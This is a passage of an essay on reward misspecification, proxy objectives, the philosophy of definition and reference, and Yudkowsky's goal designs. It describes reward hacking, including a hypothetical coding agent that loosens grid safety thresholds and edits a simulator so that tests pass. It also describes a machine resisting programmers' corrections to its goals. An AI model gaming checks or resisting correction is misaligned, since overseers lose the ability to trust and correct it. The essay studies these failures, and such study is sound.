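A proxy can also go wrong without omitting anything, for instance by weighting things badly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a separate work from the one on ambiguous rewards, ask when *any* improvement on a proxy is safe. Let *J*(π) be the total discounted reward that a policy π earns on average. Two reward functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

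*J*<sub>1</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>1</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>2</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>2</sub>(π′)

so that switching from one policy to the other raises the first score and lowers the second.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. A plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and leaving the kitchen dirty can at most cancel that gain. Roughly, a proxy may omit details as long as together they matter no more than any single detail it includes.

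But this safety depends on each plan fixing which rooms the robot cleans. Suppose the robot can also act at random. Plan A always cleans only the attic, which scores 1 on the proxy and has a value of 1 to the owner. Plan B cleans the attic nine times in ten and always cleans the kitchen, which scores 0.9 on the proxy and has a value of 1.9 to the owner. Switching from B to A raises the proxy score by 0.1 but lowers the value to the owner by 0.9.

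The main theorem generalizes this to any set of policies that contains an open set, in environments with finitely many states and actions. Roughly, such a set contains some policy and every policy reachable from it by a small enough change in action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives all its policies the same value, then both rank the policies in the set identically. The only exceptions to hackability are therefore equivalent reward functions, such as those that differ only by potential shaping, and trivial ones that make every policy in the set equally good. The paper's abstract mentions only the exception for constant rewards.

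The theorem covers the set of all policies that choose actions based on the current state, the set of all policies within some fixed margin of the best, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies. A designer therefore can't avoid the problem by considering only good or mostly predictable policies. The theorem doesn't cover finite sets. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any finite set with at least two policies that differ in how often they visit states and take actions, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to that reward function. The set of all deterministic policies is finite in these environments, which is why the two-room proxy worked at first.

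A policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has one direction in which the score rises fastest. When small changes in every direction are available, any two reward functions with different directions will have some changes that raise one score and lower the other.

The theorem implies little about likely harm. Without further weighting, "hackable" means only that raising the proxy is not guaranteed to avoid lowering the objective. A single pair of policies that the two rank in opposite order makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is a thousandth of a point and no training run would ever go from one policy to the other. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the objective. As Skalse and colleagues remark, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve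 climate change along the way. They suggest weighting each disagreement by its size and by how likely training is to encounter it.

### Nine proxies in simulation

Estimating the chance that maximizing a proxy lowers the value it stands for takes experiments. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic set of these in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine deliberately faulty proxies in four simulators of road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They scored each agent on the reward they had designated as true, and in particular tested whether larger neural networks did better or worse.

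They sorted the proxies by type of fault. A proxy with *misweighting* includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. One with the wrong *ontology* uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as the average speed of cars instead of the average commuting time. One with the wrong *scope* measures the right thing over too small an area or period.

| Type of fault | Proxies | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden change in behavior |
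|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong ontology | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The traffic case shows the ontological fault most clearly. Cars on a ramp had to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward favored short commutes, and the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with only a slight delay to the other cars. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. The change came suddenly at a certain network size, and extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted it.

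In the COVID-19 simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of an outbreak, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low but would have been unpopular. In the insulin case, the proxy measured the patient's risk of dangerous glucose levels, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk by using more insulin. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, the extra insulin cost more than the lower risk saved. Whether this counts as harm depends on the patient, since someone with good insurance might prefer the proxy's result. Pan and colleagues chose cost as the objective with a poorer patient in mind.

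Maximizing the fourth ontological proxy did not lower the true reward, which was the game score in Riverraid. The proxy rewarded agents for keeping their plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Better agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points. However, a few agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

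Misweighting looks safer in the table only if we judge by network size. When Pan and colleagues varied the length of training on a misweighted Atari proxy, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. They also found that a good correlation between proxy and true reward gave little protection against this kind of fall. In most of the settings, the two were positively correlated across runs, even for agents whose true reward had dropped. Only the speed proxy on the merging highway had a negative correlation.

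The experiments show that the rise and fall in Neth's table can happen when a system learns by trial and error, and that the damage can start abruptly when the system becomes more capable. But they covered only nine hand-made proxies, so they can't establish how often maximizing a proxy lowers the value it stands for. The networks were also small and specialized, very different from the language models later caught reward hacking.

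### Rewarding the means

Some proxies fail because they reward steps toward the objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables, even though she would prefer healthier ice cream.

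In reinforcement learning, the *reward* of a state is what it is worth in itself, and its *value* includes what it is likely to lead to. A proxy *conflates* the two if, apart from scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β)*r* + β*V*

where *r* is the true reward, *V* the value under the best policy, and β a number above 0 and at most 1 that gives the degree of conflation. One might expect this to be harmless or even helpful, since it pays a system for getting into promising positions.

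Marklund and colleagues disprove this with a three-state environment, which we can picture as a gardener's year. Waiting for the season is worth 0, sowing is unpleasant work worth −1, and the harvest is worth 100. On each day of waiting, there is a 1% chance that sowing season begins. After sowing, the gardener can keep sowing or move on to the harvest, which leads back to waiting. A full cycle takes 102 days on average and yields 99, or about 0.97 a day.

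Suppose someone notices that sowing leads to harvests and writes a proxy that gives 5 for each day of sowing but is otherwise correct. Under this proxy, the full cycle yields 105 in 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, while sowing every day yields 5 a day. A system that maximizes the proxy therefore never harvests. Its true reward is −1 a day, which is worse than waiting idly and the worst average possible in this environment. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the same thing happens once the harvest is valuable enough and the season rare enough.

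Potential shaping avoids this because its bonuses cancel over a full run, whereas the gardener's proxy gives the bonus again every day. The danger is greatest when a system can't visit the rewarding state often and when the step before it is unpleasant but easy to repeat.

The mistake can also come from a standard method of learning rewards. People compare pairs of short clips of behavior, and the method assumes that they judge only what happens within each clip. If they also consider what is likely to happen afterward, the method credits the present state with value expected later. Marklund and colleagues prove that in the simplest case, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value. However, the theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state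 example, and they expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real learned rewards, so it is unclear how often the problem is severe in practice.

### When a loss becomes a catastrophe

A gardener who never harvests is badly off, but the world around her is intact. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a faulty objective leads to something much worse. They assume that rewards depend only on outcomes, and that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

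An agent that doesn't know what to aim for can do much more harm than one that doesn't know how to act, because it is competent. A robot that moves at random falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superhumanly capable robot that maximizes a random reward function rearranges the world to suit a goal unrelated to anyone's wishes. In a more concrete example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

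The main theorem gives a minimum for the information a designer must supply to keep such an agent's performance above a chosen safety threshold. In bits, the proxy must contain at least

(1/*p*) × *D*

about the true reward. Here *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, that is, the chance that a capable agent aiming for that outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an agent would achieve with an unrelated reward. The factor 1/*p* appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be within reach. The agent takes the highest-ranked outcome it can get, so the ranking has to be right about a long list of alternatives.

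The size of this number depends on the inputs. If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome is 1, an unrelated reward would achieve 0.01, and *p* is one in a million, then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, less than a third of a megabyte. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might include millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that no designer could supply enough information relies on these informal estimates as well as on the theorem.

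The theorem also assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of all the others, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within known groups of outcomes, but not between them, and *p* becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps if all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together. But if a group is as broad as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", a capable agent could nearly always reach some part of it. Then 1/*p* would be close to 1, and most of the burden would disappear. The result is strongest for objectives with many unrelated parts, and it concerns an objective that the designer fixes once, before the agent learns about its environment.

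Any such result needs a definition of catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale that runs between two values. The upper one, the *baseline value*, is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The lower one, the *orthogonal value*, is the worth of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. If players have spent months building a city in the computer game Minecraft, the baseline value is that of the city and its further growth, and the orthogonal value is that of a world filled with random blocks. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it lies at least a fraction η of the way down from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. The scale doesn't use the best or worst possible performance, because an agent can fall short of the best and still be useful, and comparing it with the worst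 assumes that it wants to do harm.

They calculate both marks for a small grid in which people gradually move toward a place they like. The baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the progress they would still make. An agent that stayed put forever would therefore score 4.1, which is 47% of the way from the baseline down to the orthogonal value, without having destroyed anything. On this scale, losing future progress counts the same as losing past progress. Neth's actual balance compares the end state only with the starting state, so it would not count a standstill as a loss.

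## Can a definition be right in every possible case and still miss the meaning?

The proxies described so far each failed in some possible case, such as a cloth over the lens, a plucked fowl, or a level with the coin in the middle. A designer might hope for a proxy that fails in no possible case, and so has the same intension as the objective. Philosophers have long looked for definitions of this kind, which they call *analyses*, and still disagree about whether even a perfect one captures what a word means.

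### The paradox of analysis

"A brother is a male sibling" looks like a perfect analysis. Nobody could be a brother without being a male sibling, or a male sibling without being a brother. But in 1942 C. H. Langford put a puzzle about such statements to G. E. Moore, one of the founders of analytic philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptions of Analysis in Analytic Philosophy* states it in general form. Applied to brothers, it runs:

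1. Either "brother" and "male sibling" have the same meaning, or they don't.
2. If they do, then "a brother is a male sibling" means the same as "a brother is a brother", which is trivial.
3. If they don't, the analysis is incorrect, because it was supposed to give the meaning of "brother".
4. So no analysis is both correct and informative.

The conclusion is hard to accept, because a child who finds out that brothers are male siblings has learned something. Moore thought that a correct analysis uses two expressions for one concept, and that the statement must somehow be about the expressions as well. But he couldn't explain how, and he admitted that he couldn't solve the puzzle (O'Connor, 2009, *Moore and the Paradox of Analysis*). One difficulty with his suggestion is that a French child can learn the same fact about brothers without learning anything about English words.

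Frege's distinction between sense and reference offers another solution. An analysis could be correct because both expressions pick out the same thing, and informative because they present it differently. For general terms, having the same extension is not enough, or "creature with a kidney" would be a correct analysis of "creature with a heart". Requiring the same intension rules out that analysis but still allows "male sibling" as an analysis of "brother". But this solution works only if two expressions can agree in every possible case and still differ in sense.

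Moore had used similar reasoning in 1903 to argue that nobody can define "good". If someone proposes that the good is whatever causes pleasure, we can understand the proposal and still ask whether what causes pleasure is good, whereas it makes no sense to ask whether what is good is good. The same happens with "what we desire to desire", and Moore thought it would happen with any other candidate. He concluded that "good", like "yellow", stands for something simple, which can't be defined by listing its parts and qualities as a horse can.

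This *open question argument* has the same weakness as the paradox. If an open question were enough to refute a definition, anyone who had to think before agreeing that a brother is a male sibling could refute that definition. The argument also concerns only meaning. Even if "good" and "causes pleasure" differ in meaning, they might still apply to the same things in every possible case, as "water" and "H<sub>2</sub>O" do, although people could sensibly ask whether water was H<sub>2</sub>O.

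### Three angles and three sides

A non-ethical example is the pair "triangular" (having three angles) and "trilateral" (having three sides). Every closed figure with straight sides has as many angles as sides, so the two words have the same intension. They still seem to differ in meaning, so the difference is hyperintensional.

Such differences are common in thought and speech, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021). People are more inclined to expect success when told they have a 40% chance of succeeding than when told they have a 60% chance of failing. If you ought to call your sister, it would still be odd to conclude that you ought to call her and be identical to yourself, although you can't do one without the other. Even David Lewis, who explained most things in terms of possible worlds, suggested giving properties an internal structure to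 distinguish "triangular" from "trilateral".

Timothy Williamson rejects this kind of evidence. He argues that our intuitions about such pairs come from rough mental shortcuts, and that a theory that adds distinctions to accommodate them is *overfitting*, or fitting the noise in its data. For example, we accept that Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox, but not that she is a female fox because she is a vixen. Yet "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms, so the two explanations can't differ in meaning. Williamson says we prefer the first because we like to explain the less familiar by the more familiar. His critics reply that he has misdescribed the shortcuts, and some cite experiments on how people judge conditional sentences.

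The Philosophers' Magazine's *Hyperintensionality* separates two views that are easy to confuse. The first, about the world, is that two facts that can't occur apart are a single fact. The second, about language, is that two words that can't apply apart have the same meaning. Someone could accept the first view and reject the second, holding that a figure's three-sidedness and three-angledness are one fact but that the two words differ in meaning. The distinction is useful for AI because a reward function assigns numbers to outcomes, while instructions and definitions are made of words.

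### Jackson's argument about ethical words

Frank Jackson argues in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* that every ethical predicate, such as "good" or "right", has a perfect proxy in purely descriptive terms. He starts from *supervenience*, the principle that two possible worlds can't differ ethically unless they also differ descriptively. For example, if one judge acted rightly and another wrongly, something else about the two cases must be different too.

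Course notes by the philosopher Robert Brandom set out the next steps. For any ethical sentence, such as "the judge acted rightly", we can describe each possible world in which it is true, completely and in descriptive terms, and join the descriptions with "or". The resulting long sentence is true wherever the ethical sentence is, because one of the descriptions fits. The ethical sentence must also be true wherever the long one is, because otherwise two worlds with the same complete description would differ ethically. The same method gives each ethical predicate a corresponding descriptive predicate that applies to exactly the same things in every possible world.

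Jackson then adds the principle, examined in *Necessarily Coextensive Predicates and Reduction*, that predicates which necessarily apply to the same things ascribe the same property. It follows that rightness is a descriptive property. He replies to Moore by comparing ethics to arithmetic. As *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited* (2002) explains, we can sensibly doubt even a correct result of a long addition because we might have made a mistake. In the same way, we can doubt a correct definition of rightness because the route from description to ethics is long and complicated.

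Many critics accept the matching predicate and deny the last step. If "triangular" and "trilateral" ascribe different properties, then rightness could also differ from the property ascribed by its matching descriptive predicate. *Naturalism and Normativity* accepts supervenience but treats facts about what we ought to do as a kind of their own, and rejects Jackson's conception of properties as unsuitable for discussing them. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects to an earlier step, arguing that the matching predicate follows only from forms of supervenience that are stronger and more doubtful than the one Jackson cites. So even a philosopher suspicious of hyperintensional distinctions can reject the argument.

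Even if Jackson is right about the matching predicate, a designer couldn't use it as a proxy. Its description might be infinitely long, and the first step in writing it is to collect every possible world in which the judge acted rightly. Anyone who could do this would already have a complete test for rightness. The argument shows at most that a perfect proxy exists, and it gives no way of finding one.

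### Concepts with unclear boundaries

Rudolf Carnap had a different aim for definitions. In *explication*, we replace a vague concept with a more exact one and judge the replacement by how useful it is. Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), in *A Guided Tour of Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, describe it as an effort to improve defective meanings, mainly by the standards of good theory. A hospital does something similar when it replaces "clean" with "fewer than a set number of bacteria per square centimeter." The replacement isn't intended to mean the same as "clean," so a difference in meaning is no objection to it. But the hospital has changed its objective, and someone has to check that the new one still serves its patients, since a floor with few bacteria and a puddle of oil would pass.

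The search for exact definitions may also rest on a mistake about ordinary concepts. In *How do people use and appraise concepts?*, the psychologist James Hampton applies *prototype theory* to everyday words. According to this theory, a concept consists of weighted properties and a threshold, and something belongs to the category if the weights of the properties it has add up to at least the threshold.

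Suppose an activity gets 3 points for competition, 2 for training and 3 for physical exertion, and counts as a sport if it scores at least 5. Football has all three properties and scores 8. Chess scores 5 without exertion, jogging to get fit scores 5 without competition, and a race across a playground scores 6 without training. No single property is necessary, so a definition that lists required properties will exclude some sports. But the weights and the threshold together are an exact rule. Prototype theory alone therefore doesn't rule out a perfect proxy, though the proxy would have to add up weighted properties rather than list requirements.

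Hampton's data raise a harder problem, because people don't seem to apply any single rule. In one of his studies, 54% of a sample agreed that an elevator is a vehicle, but 80% of another sample from the same population agreed that it is a machine that is a vehicle. This can't happen if "vehicle" refers to a fixed set of things, because every machine that is a vehicle is a vehicle. He thinks mentioning machines makes people give more weight to the properties that machines and vehicles share, and an elevator has those properties.

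Individuals also differ in stable ways. When Italian students rated how typical items were of a category and how important properties were to it, their ratings correlated at only about 0.4 to 0.5 with one another's, but at about 0.6 to 0.8 with their own ratings from a week apart. Two people who ask for a clean room may therefore have somewhat different objectives, and a proxy that fits one perfectly will be slightly wrong for the other.

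Hampton concedes that this picture fits some concepts poorly. For tigers and gold, appearance matters less than underlying nature, and a car needs more than a motor and wheels, since the motor has to turn the wheels. But if an objective depends on a concept with an unclear boundary, an exact proxy can't match it in every case, because the proxy classifies cases that the concept leaves open.

### Chang on non-evaluative proxies

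The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang draws the stronger conclusion that proxies for value necessarily fail in the long run, even if they work at first. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang argued that AI design depends on two mistakes. The first, which she calls "values proxy", is the assumption that we can always achieve something valuable, across a wide range of circumstances, by pursuing a stand-in that doesn't mention value. Her example is a hiring program that looks for the best candidate by matching applicants' CVs with those of current staff, and so marks people down for belonging to groups the firm hasn't hired from.

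Chang recommends that machines mostly process evaluative facts, such as whether a candidate is reliable or morally good, instead of descriptive stand-ins for them. She also thinks these machines should be small and specialized, with a different system for each kind of value question.

If "necessarily" means that no descriptive condition could match a value in every case, Chang's claim conflicts with the first half of Jackson's argument. The two are compatible if she means that no condition short enough to write down would work across many circumstances. This weaker claim is more plausible, and it is enough to support her warning to designers. Chang says she has reasons from the theory of value but doesn't give them, so it is hard to tell which claim they support.

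Her remedy also has a problem. We can give a machine the fact that a candidate is reliable only through some record, such as a manager's rating. But the existence of a rating is itself a descriptive fact, and managers make mistakes. Ratings may be much better evidence of reliability than a CV's resemblance to other people's, but they are still proxies.

### When the difference reaches a reward function

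Two descriptions that give the same number to every outcome define the same reward function, just as *x* + *x* and 2*x* do. They therefore have the same optimal policies in every environment, since the best way to act depends only on the numbers. The reward function doesn't capture any hyperintensional difference between the descriptions. The test of intention that Ward and colleagues proposed can't reveal such a difference either, because it requires guaranteeing one outcome without the other, and nobody can guarantee that a closed figure has three angles without giving it three sides.

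So a machine that maximizes the right number in every case does what its designer wants, however she worded the objective. But real systems rarely meet all the conditions this requires. None of the works discussed here explains how the difference in meaning could start to affect what the machine does, but the definitions suggest three ways.

The first is that the list of outcomes may leave out a distinction. Suppose a machine bends wire into triangles, and its designer considers only closed figures. Rewarding three straight sides and rewarding three corners then look like the same function. But the wire doesn't have to close. Bent into a Z, it has three sides and two corners, and bent into a W, it has four sides and three corners. A machine rewarded for three sides can therefore make a Z, and one rewarded for three corners can make a W, without ever joining the ends to form a triangle. The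 two descriptions agree on every figure the designer considered but differ on others the machine can make. This is the same mistake as leaving the lens out of the cleaning robot's table, though it is harder to notice when geometry seems to guarantee the match.

The difference can also return when a system doesn't know what a description refers to. Suppose a machine has buttons numbered 0 to 9. One reward function gives a reward of 10 for pressing button 1, and another gives 10 for pressing the button that matches the last digit of 7<sup>100</sup>. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1. This means 7<sup>100</sup> ends in 1 and couldn't have ended in anything else, so the two functions are the same.

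Suppose the machine can either press a button or take a guaranteed reward of 4. Under the first description, it presses button 1 and gets 10. Under the second, if it has worked out only that the digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9 and assigns each the same probability, pressing any one of those buttons has an expected reward of 10 × ¼ = 2.5, so it takes the 4.

The usual possible-worlds model of knowledge can't represent this machine, because in that model everyone knows all the consequences of what they know. The *Hyperintensionality* entry calls this the problem of *logical omniscience*. A machine that did the calculation would treat the two descriptions alike, so better reasoning should shrink this kind of gap, but it will help less when the machine is uncertain about the world rather than arithmetic.

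The last way involves learning. If training supplies only outcomes and numbers, the designer's words make no difference. Two designers who wrote "three corners" and "three sides" in their notes would get the same machine if they ran the same training program on the same data. The words matter when they affect what the system receives. If one system receives a count of corners and the other a count of sides, they may classify a triangle with a rounded corner differently.

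Wording also matters when people supply the training labels. Hampton's participants judged the same elevator differently when the question changed, and people react differently to a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of failure. A system that learns from such answers can learn a different reward function for each wording, even if the wordings are logically equivalent. A language model may be even more sensitive to wording because it reads the description itself. Researchers have tested this by training models on the same reward under different stated meanings.

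### Goals that no reward function fits

If the objective gives a number to every outcome, a matching reward function exists, because the designer could use those numbers as the rewards. But people's goals don't come with numbers, and reinforcement learning usually gives rewards one step at a time. Many researchers still accept the *reward hypothesis* that we can understand every goal as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal.

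*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes a result by Michael Bowling and colleagues on when a reward function can capture a goal. The result assumes that a goal amounts to a ranking of possible outcomes, and that a reward function captures the goal if it ranks the outcomes in the same way. A *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current step, can capture the goal if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for rational choice between gambles.

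| Axiom | What it requires, roughly |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better. |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. |
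| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures shrinks the difference in their value by a factor γ and doesn't reverse their order. |

Ordinary goals can violate the last axiom. Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen and then a bathroom that share a drain, and can use bleach or vinegar in each. The two products give off a toxic gas when they mix, so the owner wants the robot to use the same one in both rooms and doesn't care which. The reward for each step depends only on the room and the product. For bleach twice to score higher than bleach and then vinegar, bleach must get a higher reward than vinegar in the bathroom. But for vinegar twice to score higher than vinegar and then bleach, vinegar must get the higher reward there, so no choice of rewards can express the owner's preference.

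The solution is to add the product used in the kitchen to the description of the robot's situation in the bathroom. The reward for using bleach in the bathroom can then be high if the robot used bleach in the kitchen and low if it used vinegar. The goal was already clear, but the robot's description of its situation left out something the goal depended on.

The independence axiom excludes some attitudes to risk. In a problem from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Let nothing be worth 0, and let *a* and *b* be the values of $1 million and $5 million. The first preference requires *a* > 0.89*a* + 0.10*b*, or 0.11*a* > 0.10*b*. The second requires the opposite, 0.10*b* > 0.11*a*.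 People dispute whether these preferences are a mistake, but a designer who thinks they are reasonable can't represent them with the expected value of any reward assigned to the amounts won.

Chang's second objection to AI design concerns the axiom of completeness. In a hard choice, as *Human in the Loop!* defines it, we can compare the options, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Chang calls them *on a par*. A career in law and a career in philosophy might be on a par for someone. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make law the better choice, but it often doesn't settle the matter. A single number for each career can't represent this, because if neither number is higher, they must be equal.

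Chang wants machines to recognize hard choices and pass them to people. She argues that a coin flip is always a permissible way to choose between options that are merely uncertain, incomparable or vaguely described, but never a permissible way to make a hard choice. A person can instead commit to one option, and in her view the commitment itself gives that option value it didn't have before. A machine might predict which career someone would commit to, but she thinks that if the person never made the commitment, acting on the prediction would misalign the machine with the person's values. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she compared letting a machine decide to letting well-meaning parents choose one's career and spouse. The choices might not be bad, but they would make one into the person someone else had in mind.

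*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) disputes parts of this. It argues that picking arbitrarily is permissible in at least some hard choices, and that Chang assumes without argument that an aligned machine must identify hard choices as people do. The objection has some force when little is at stake. If two desserts are on a par, most people would rather have either one than answer a question from a machine.

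Designers could also keep several reward functions without combining them, which leaves some options unranked. *The Specification Trap* (2025) calls this a real improvement but points out that the system still has to choose among those options. It can apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, but asking every time becomes impractical as decisions multiply.

If Chang is right about commitment, the value of a career in law partly depends on a choice that the person hasn't made yet. A designer could add the commitment to the description of the outcome, as with the bleach, and assign a higher number to a law career the person commits to than to one they drift into. The reward function would then be correct in both cases, but the machine still couldn't determine which case applied until the person committed.

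## Can an objective be fixed by pointing to a thing instead of describing it?

A designer who can't write a perfect description of an objective might try to specify it without one. People seem to do this with ordinary words. A child who knows no chemistry can ask for water, and the word refers to the right liquid even in cases the child has never considered. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how this is possible, and some writers on AI have since tried to give machines goals that work similarly.

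### Referring without a correct description

An older theory held that a name refers to whatever best fits the speaker's beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt one of Kripke's counterexamples. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, claiming that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and he texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. On the older theory, Luke's message would be a true statement about Gödel, but most people would judge it to be a false statement about Peano.

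Kripke's explanation starts with a *baptism*, in which someone attaches a name to a person or thing. Other people learn the name from the first users and pass it on. Luke's word refers to Peano because his use of it goes back, through the article and its sources, to Peano. Real words have messier histories, but the account shows how a word can refer to something its user is wrong about.

Putnam extended the idea to kinds of stuff. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes has a different chemical composition, XYZ. It looks and tastes exactly like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water". Yet the word referred to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people used it for. In Putnam's view, "water" applies to whatever is the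 same kind of stuff as the samples around us. Chemists later discovered what kind that was, without changing the word's meaning.

Speakers can also rely on experts to settle what a word refers to. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, they are wrong. Their word "beech" refers to the trees experts would classify as beeches.

On this account, "the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes" is a proxy for water. It picks out water more or less correctly in the cases people meet on Earth, but it would also wrongly count the liquid on Twin Earth as water. Malaria is a more practical example. Doctors in 1850 recognized it by its recurring fevers and often blamed bad air, but they wanted to cure the disease itself, which turned out to be an infection with a parasite. A machine rewarded for lowering patients' temperatures could have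 succeeded by giving them cold baths, which would not have cured the infection.

This also complicates Carnap's view that the rules of a language fix an expression's intension without appeal to facts. If Putnam is right, the intension of "water" depended on chemical facts that its early users didn't know. Similarly, a designer could have a definite objective without being able to state the rule that determines which outcomes satisfy it.

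### Treating the written goal as a guess

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed building a similar gap into a machine's goals, an approach he called *external reference semantics*. The machine's written goal is a fallible hypothesis about something outside the machine, namely the behavior people would want from a benevolent AI. He called this behavior "Friendliness".

He compared three ways a machine could represent its goal. If it aims to achieve whatever its goal file contains, it can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier. If it aims at the specific items in the file, such as fulfilling requests, it has no reason to replace them, but it has a reason to stop its programmers from correcting them. Suppose the file lists three goals and the programmers want to delete one. The machine predicts that allowing the change will serve only two of its current goals,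 while preventing it will serve all three.

Yudkowsky's preferred machine aims at the external thing that the items describe imperfectly, and it treats a correction as evidence about that thing. In his example, the machine starts out 90% confident that an action is Friendly. The programmers usually comment on whether an action is Friendly and are rarely wrong. If they approve the action, the machine's confidence rises to 99.86%. If they object, it becomes 99.90% confident that the action is not Friendly. If they say nothing, its confidence that the action is Friendly rises to about 95%, because they are more likely to mention a problem than a success.

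This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If an outcome has a 90% chance of meeting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, Yudkowsky gives the outcome a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of being what the programmers want. (This assumes the two chances are independent and ignores outcomes that turn out right by luck when the description is wrong.) Suppose that asking the programmers would correct any mistake in the description, but with a drawback equivalent to losing 2 percentage points. If the machine could meet the corrected description 90% of the time, asking first would be worth 90% − 2% = 88%. That is more than 81%, so the machine should ask.

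Yudkowsky warned that, without careful design, even goals with probabilities attached would probably become proxies for whatever signals adjust them. If typing "that was Friendly" makes an action count as Friendly by definition, the machine can do well by controlling what people type. The keyboard then has the same role as the cleaning robot's camera. To avoid this, the machine has to treat the typing as evidence that could be wrong. It also has to believe that the programmers know something about Friendliness, and at first it believes this because they typed it in. Yudkowsky accepted that this was circular but didn't think it was a fatal problem.

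A harder question is what the external target could be, because no one can give a machine a sample of Friendliness the way people could point to the water already in lakes when they named it.

### What people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) answered that the target should be what people would want under better conditions. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

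*Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this idea to humanity. Roughly, it is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. The machine would act on those wishes where they agree. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how much to trust such a prediction. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

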